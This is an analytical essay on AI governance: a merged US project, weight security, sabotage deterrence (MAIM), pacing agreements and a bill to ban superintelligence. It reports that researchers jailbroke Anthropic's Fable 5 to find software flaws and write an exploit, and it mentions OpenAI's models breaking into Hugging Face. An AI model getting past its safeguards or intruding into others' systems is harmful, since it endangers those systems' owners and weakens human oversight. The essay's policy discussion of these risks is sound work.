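If the US government merged all the American developers, they would no longer have to beat one another to market. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete for chips, and regulation could reduce racing without a merger. But a single project would end the "race to the top" that Amodei values. Competing companies have reasons to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

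Merging American AI developers into one project could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. A merged project would have more chips than any one American company, and a longer lead would make it easier to slow down later. But the project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might also merge its own developers in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

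Suppose the United States is three months ahead. Pooling its companies' chips in one project makes research 1.3 times as fast, but bureaucracy slows it by a fifth. The project then works 1.04 times as fast as the companies did before (1.3 × 0.8), and after a year the lead has grown by about half a month of progress at the old pace. If China reacts by working 10 per cent faster, the lead instead shrinks to 2.3 months. These numbers are invented, and no one knows the real ones well enough to say whether a merger would lengthen the lead.

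A merger could also make it harder to use the lead for safety. A president who had told voters the project existed to beat China would find it difficult to pause it for six months to fix a safety problem.

Bureaucratic delay might be the largest effect of a single project. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI could welcome the delay, since it would leave more time to solve alignment. But bureaucracy also slows safety research, unlike a pause meant to let safety catch up. History gives little guidance. The Manhattan Project was fast, but it started work that hardly anyone else in the West was doing, so it doesn't show what happens when a government merges active competitors. Nuclear fusion research focused on one type of reactor for decades and made slow progress, though the cause may have been a lack of suitable magnets and materials.

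### The effect on security

A thief who wants a frontier model's weights has to break into only one of the companies that have them. If three companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). A single project with the same 20 per cent risk would be much safer, and more money and help from intelligence agencies could probably reduce that risk further. But the project would also be a more attractive target. If foreign states attacked it earlier and harder, its risk could rise to 49 per cent, and the advantage would disappear. A very large project might also have as many buildings and employees to protect as the companies it replaced.

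A 2024 RAND study defined five levels of security for model weights. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but according to Belfield, no company met even that level at the time. The highest level is meant to stop the most capable states. Reaching it could require intrusive vetting, windowless offices, a ban on personal devices and perhaps the exclusion of foreign researchers. A company that adopted such rules alone would lose staff to its competitors and move more slowly than they do.

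A government could solve that problem by imposing the same rules on every company, so strong security doesn't require merging them. Secrecy doesn't guarantee security either, since the Manhattan Project had several Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

Better security would probably keep out criminals more reliably than it would keep out China, which has the skill to get past strong defences and a powerful motive to try. A merger might therefore do more to stop dangerous models from spreading to small groups than to protect the American lead, although the added difficulty would discourage some Chinese attacks too.

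### The effect on power

A single project would almost certainly concentrate power. When several companies compete, each has to sell good models to keep its customers, and each employs experts who could recognise and expose misconduct by another. A single project would remove these checks and have less reason to give the public its best models. It would also be so close to the executive branch that neither could easily restrain the other. This would make it easier to seize power by the methods Davidson and colleagues describe.

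Congress could limit the project to training and testing models, and require it to give slightly weaker versions to companies that would adapt and sell them. It could also ban the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But a later government could repeal these rules, or ignore them once the project was powerful enough. Separate companies wouldn't need anyone's permission to keep competing.

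High training costs alone don't create a monopoly, though some people think they will make a single project inevitable. Belfield expects a frontier data centre in 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But if each developer has to spend $100 billion and the market is worth $500 billion, five developers of equal size can recover their costs. The market has room for only one if it is worth less than $200 billion.

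A government could still keep one developer from pulling too far ahead if there were no merger. It could make the leader sell cheap access to a model almost as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. These rules would also help careless competitors, so they would need safety conditions.

A single American project seems more likely to do harm than good, because it would concentrate power, while its effects on security and on the race with China could be good or bad. This conclusion is weak, and it depends on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. Suppose merging the companies into one project would cut that risk by a tenth but raise the risk of someone seizing power from 2 to 4 per cent. If both outcomes are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only if the risk of losing control is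 above 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, the merger would remove one percentage point of that risk and add two points of the other, whereas at 40 per cent it would remove four points and add two.

How well a single project is run could matter more than whether there is one project or several companies. A single project would be about as careful as the person the president chose to run it, and if that person were reckless, no careful competitor would be left. But a single project with an independent board might be safer than several companies under a weak regulator.

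### Would rivals let one project finish?

Other states might sabotage an American project without waiting to see how well it was governed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if any state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible sabotage ranging from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres. It adds that the threat alone might persuade states to hold back, if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

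Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a promise of peaceful use would not reassure rival states. If only one country had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and Russia, for example, would not stake its survival on American assurances. States could act on this fear, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and most AI developers have weak security.

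A simple calculation shows when an attack would make sense. Let p be the chance that a rival's project will lead to domination, q the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and r the chance that sabotage would start a war. If domination is as bad as war, a state does better to attack when

q × p > r.

With q = 0.5 and r = 0.2, it would attack if it thought p was above 40 per cent. Beijing would put p higher for a national project whose declared aim is to beat China than for several companies selling their models around the world. It might put p lower for an allied partnership because, as Belfield argues, an American president could hardly persuade several allies to join a surprise attack in secret.

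Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, dispute all three quantities. They doubt that p is high, because China may stay only months behind or steal the model. They also question q, because a state can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. r could be large, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A state's threat of sabotage won't deter its enemies if they expect it to back down.

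The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat of attack loses its project, just as it would if the attack succeeded. If attacks succeed half the time, the state has an even chance of keeping its project by carrying on and no chance by giving in. The threat then works only if an attack would do damage beyond ending the project, or if the state can give in without losing everything.

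Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line allows for the second possibility. They want states to threaten sabotage mainly against fully autonomous AI research, so a state could respect the line and keep the rest of its AI industry. They also argue that the threat is useful even if a rival defies it, because protecting its project against attack diverts resources from research.

However, it may be hard to tell when a rival has crossed that line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than supporters of MAIM admit. METR, whose staff had worked inside Anthropic, could estimate the acceleration there only roughly, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

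Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. No one knows which cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and so far no one has taken the grid down. But taking down a power grid is a distinct act, whereas every frontier developer already uses AI in its research and could move gradually towards full automation without a clear moment of decision. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem.

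MAIM would probably be temporary even if it worked. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects better chips and algorithms to undermine it over time, but notes that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* relates MAIM to a 2023 call for an international moratorium that states would enforce by airstrike if necessary. Such enforcement depends on states recognising dangerous progress early enough to stop it.

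Two RAND proposals rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) adds mutual restraint and assurance.

A single project would make this conflict between security and stability worse. Gathering most of the country's chips in a few places would make the project easier for rivals to watch and attack. Its managers would want to protect it, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening AI projects against sabotage can look like a drastic escalation. The project could guard its weights closely and still let foreign inspectors see how it used its chips, but if it were safe from attack, China would have no assurance of being able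 to stop it.

### The order on Fable 5

The US government can decide who uses a frontier model without owning the project that built it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

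According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trigger was that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbroken" it, and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company had refused. Sacks called the result a working cyber weapon.

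Anthropic considered the danger minor. It found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, this bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases, because no model's safeguards are perfect.

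But the government had reason to worry about more than one bypass. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, and the AI Security Institute had also found ways around them. A temporary restriction was therefore defensible, even if the Amazon report was weak evidence for it.

The legal basis was doubtful. Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce imposed a licence requirement on one company through a confidential letter, without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted access for all foreign nationals. Customers who send questions to Fable 5 never receive its weights, and the department had previously treated cloud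 computing as a service outside its export rules. On 23 June a legal technology company challenged the order in court.

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June. According to the letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, it allowed selected organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again and lifted the bar on Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

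By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. The company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce therefore gained influence over models Anthropic had not yet built, without a court ruling or a new law.

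OpenAI accepted a similar limit without a formal order. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as ad hoc regulation.

Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process based on technical evidence and protected against political favouritism. Favouritism was a reasonable worry because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The government could also restrict public access to such models while using them itself. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model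 to carry out cyberattacks.

The order did less harm than it could have because Anthropic had competitors. For 18 days, customers could use GPT-5.5, an open-weight model or one of Anthropic's older models. If a single national project had supplied all frontier AI, the same order could have cut off every foreign user and left them with no comparable alternative.

### A frontier model without the United States

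Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Belfield had already considered how middle powers might build a frontier model together if the United States shut them out. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would contribute chips and chipmaking equipment. Britain and Canada would provide researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia would supply cheap electricity.

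Belfield calls this a second-best option, after a partnership with the United States, and doubts it would be easy. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American protection against China, and Washington could threaten to withdraw it. Money is another obstacle. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, or €14 to 20 billion a year. That is far less than the hundreds of billions Belfield expects a frontier data centre to need by 2030.

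The plan might still be useful as a bargaining tool. If the allies could credibly threaten to keep their chips and researchers for themselves, the United States would have more reason to guarantee them access and a say in how it uses the technology. Actually building the model would make it harder for the United States or China to dominate everyone else, but it would also add a developer that could lose control of a system or have its weights stolen.

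A government that mainly fears losing access could more cheaply run an open-weight model on its own hardware. But the best such model comes from China, and neither its developer, Moonshot, nor the Chinese government is obliged to make the next one available abroad.

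## Can leading developers slow down together without securing their own dominance?

The leading companies could slow down without merging if they agreed on a limit and could check that everyone kept to it. Supporters call this pacing. An agreement would let a cautious developer slow down without losing its lead to a careless one. It could also let the leading companies decide how fast anyone else may catch up.

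### Why each developer carries on alone

In this example, two equally strong developers, A and B, can each slow down or continue. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's value first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both continue, so both prefer slowing down together. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by slowing down too. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by slowing down. A therefore continues whatever it expects B to do. B reasons in the same way, and both end up with 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies to the AI companies.

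Verification makes cheating less attractive because a developer that cheats may not gain from it. Let v be the chance that inspectors catch cheating early enough for the other developer to resume, which leaves both with 1. The expected value of cheating is then v × 1 + (1 − v) × 4, or 4 − 3v. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so a developer does better by cheating only if v is below one third.

Inspectors have to be much more reliable when a developer has more to gain from cheating. If it could win lasting dominance worth 10 by continuing in secret, they would need a 78 per cent chance of catching it. False alarms also make the agreement harder to sustain. If inspectors wrongly report a breach 20 per cent of the time and the agreement then collapses, complying is worth only 2.6, and v has to exceed 47 per cent even with the original values. Automated AI research makes both problems worse,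 since a secret lead could be more valuable and inspectors would have less time to notice it.

A developer that fears disaster more might rank the outcomes differently. If it values racing ahead alone at 2, it would rather slow down as long as the other developer does too. With the remaining values unchanged, it slows down if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. In that case, verification mainly reassures honest developers.

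Developers find it harder to reassure one another as their number grows. A company that is 80 per cent sure its only rival will comply would slow down. With four rivals, each independently 80 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all four will is only 41 per cent. If a single cheat ruins the agreement, the company would not slow down. Agreements are therefore easier when few developers are near the frontier, so a plan to slow down can become an argument for keeping their number small.

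### Anthropic's conditional offer

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It said it expected to slow down or pause if reliable means of verification existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Axios, no frontier developer had previously called explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. But Anthropic did not promise to slow down or pause, and its expectation depends on a verification system that nobody has built.

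Anthropic acknowledged it could stop alone immediately, but thought this would do little except change who leads. The world would still have no process for deciding what to do with the extra time. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. A meaningful pause would need well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

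Checking compliance would be harder than it was for nuclear missiles. Anthropic points out that a company can hide a training run much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and that the chips and electricity used for training have many other uses. The United States and the Soviet Union verified the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, but such arrangements took decades to develop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the company's proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

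A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, cites research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) indicating that outsiders can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if they have enough information about how it ran. An inspector could therefore rerun a sample of the work a company had declared and check whether the results matched. This might expose a training run disguised as customer service. It would not reveal undeclared chips, so inspectors would also need to know where the chips are.

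### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back an international effort to develop technical tools and forms of governance that would let people control how fast automated AI development advances.

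A first-day copy of the list, preserved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories include Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind; and Sutskever. Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's AI company conspicuously absent.

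Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The letter therefore doesn't show what most employees think, and Anthropic's staff supplied almost half the signatures. It is better evidence of what the people in charge of research think, because a much larger share of them signed.

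OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to help develop the tools for doing so under US government leadership, with other companies and the open-source community. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter was therefore partly a company position as well as an appeal from employees.

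The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause. In Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later. The signatories proposed no trigger for a slowdown and didn't say which developers it would cover. They also didn't mention open-weight models or licences.

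This vagueness made the letter easier to sign. Nate Soares of MIRI called it progress but thought it played down the danger. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but expected that many fewer people would have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter a week later, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

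Other critics wondered why the signatories needed a government. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The payoff table answers this objection if the slowdown is long. The objection is stronger for short slowdowns, because Anthropic later delayed a training run by six weeks without an agreement.

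### The September plan and competition law

The discussion moved from tools to a slowdown in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, and that the tradeoff would be worthwhile.

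Amodei had published a more detailed plan, which Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe. The leading companies would work with the US government and other democracies to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei also listed four possible agreements with authoritarian states, starting with the easiest:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
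2. tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, perhaps through a global standards body
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
4. a substantial reduction in the overall pace of AI development, or even a pause

He thinks a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. He compares such a speed limit to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent.

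An agreement between companies to slow down could be illegal without special permission, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, had raised this problem in July. Amodei wants the US government to grant waivers. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before working on safety. A company can take steps such as better monitoring on its own, but a joint limit on speed would probably need legal permission.

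Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. He pointed out that a handful of powerful companies in one country would be setting the standards and the pace of development for everyone. Gomez also has an interest, because Cohere would have to compete under rules written by larger companies.

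The government could meet part of his objection by setting the limit itself after a public consultation. Companies would then be obeying a regulation and would not need to make a deal with each other. If the government preferred a waiver, it could restrict the waiver to safety measures, exclude discussion of prices or customers, let the waiver expire after a year, and publish what the companies agreed.

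Outside inspectors alone might not solve the problem of control. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that independent audits would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies made firm, public commitments. If companies chose their own auditors and wrote the standards, they could approve one another's work while imposing the same requirements on newcomers.

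### Who would be ahead afterwards?

Critics accused the leading companies of protecting themselves even before anyone proposed a joint limit. When Amodei called in June for government powers to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. After *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous for the two leading American developers to seek global limits on the whole sector, according to The AI Daily Brief.

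The Next Web notes that critics make this charge against every safety letter from large AI companies and that nobody has proved the motive. The same suspicion applies equally to the open-weights letter published four days earlier, and OpenAI backed both letters. A better test is who would gain under each possible rule.

The table compares year-long rules for three hypothetical developers: a leader, a follower three months behind and a newcomer twelve months behind. Without a rule, all three would progress at the same speed. The figures show how far behind the leader the other two are at the end of the year, in months of progress at that speed.

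| Rule | Follower | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 12 |
| Nobody may build a model better than today's best | 0 | 0 |
| Developers within six months of the leader work at half speed | 3 | 6 |
| Everyone stops | 3 | 12 |
| Training requires a licence that the newcomer can't afford | 3 | 24 |

A ceiling at today's frontier removes the leader's advantage, because the follower reaches the ceiling after three months and the newcomer after twelve. A complete freeze preserves every gap, so it protects the leader for as long as it lasts. The licence leaves the newcomer worse off than no rule would, because the newcomer has to stop while the other two continue. Amodei's speed limit would let newcomers gain on the leaders if it applied only near the frontier, but the order would stay the same if it applied to everyone.

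Complying with a rule can cost small companies a much larger share of their budgets than large ones, even if the licence itself is free. If tests, security and audits cost $50 million a year, they take up 1 per cent of a $5 billion annual budget but half of a $100 million one. A regulator could reduce the burden on small companies by exempting models well below the frontier, paying for the tests or charging in proportion to a company's computing power. Exemptions would have to depend on what a model can do, not the size of its developer, or a small company could build a dangerous model without any checks.

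The ceiling helps followers less than the table suggests. During the year, the leader can buy chips, test ideas on small models and prepare its next training run. If it starts that run as soon as the rule ends, it may quickly regain its lead. Preventing this would require limits on research as well as on finished models, and inspectors would find the limits on research much harder to enforce.

A ceiling also loses some of the benefits of restriction, because more developers end up with a model as capable as today's best. They are all level when the ceiling lifts, so the race that follows is close and dangerous. A freeze on everyone keeps the number of capable developers down, but only by protecting those already ahead.

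Leading companies have the least reason to support a ceiling, since they would lose their whole lead. If one of them supported it anyway, that would be good evidence that it wasn't trying to entrench itself. In June, Anthropic went part of the way by offering to slow down if developers at or near the frontier did too. This might let more distant companies catch up, as in the third row of the table. But Anthropic was also worried about the least cautious developers catching up, so it would probably want some restriction on them too. Unless someone else decided which developers were too careless, this would bring back the problem of a leader judging its competitors.

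### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go much further than the companies propose. They announced a bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September, before it had a number. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a way to review models.

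Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do. A system counts if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

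According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would require companies to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. It also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify its own functions. A government department would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

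The sponsors of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards could not keep up (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They want a law to hold the companies to what they said. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill, but gives it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

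The bill could favour the leading developers, even though its sponsors don't run AI companies and have no market position to protect. A pause would preserve the gaps between American developers that are above the threshold for advanced AI, and the cost of the later approvals would fall most heavily on small companies. Foreign developers could meanwhile catch up with all the American ones. The bill would direct the government to seek an international ban and use export controls, but the domestic pause would not depend on an agreement. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, had objected to this.

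### Frontier limits and open weights

Governments could stop frontier development without banning open-weight models. A regulator could prevent the training of better models by monitoring the few computing clusters large enough for it, while people continued to publish, download, study and adapt existing models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

The bill's definitions weaken this separation. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. The clause about easy modification could be especially awkward for open-weight models, and the department couldn't remove an ability from copies people had already downloaded. Congress could avoid much of this problem by exempting models that are already public and pausing only new training above a stated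 level of capability. But any dangerous model that had already been published would then stay in circulation.

Open weights might also make a long pause harder to enforce. If the cost of matching a given model continued to fall thirteenfold every two years, a model that cost $3 billion to train would cost about $230 million to match two years later. Many more organisations could then afford to reach the ceiling, and some to exceed it, particularly if they started from published weights. A pause on frontier research might slow the fall in costs, but inspectors would still have to watch more developers every year.

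Some people reject any deliberate slowdown. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't oppose a slowdown in principle, but she considers the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggests holding companies accountable for the risks of their technology and limiting their access to electricity and water.

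Trump's argument is strongest against a slowdown that binds only American companies, because the Chinese company Moonshot is just months behind them. It is weaker against an agreement that also covers China, like the one Sanders urged him to seek with President Xi Jinping. But if the winner does take everything, each side has much more to gain by cheating, and inspectors would have to be almost certain of detecting it in time.
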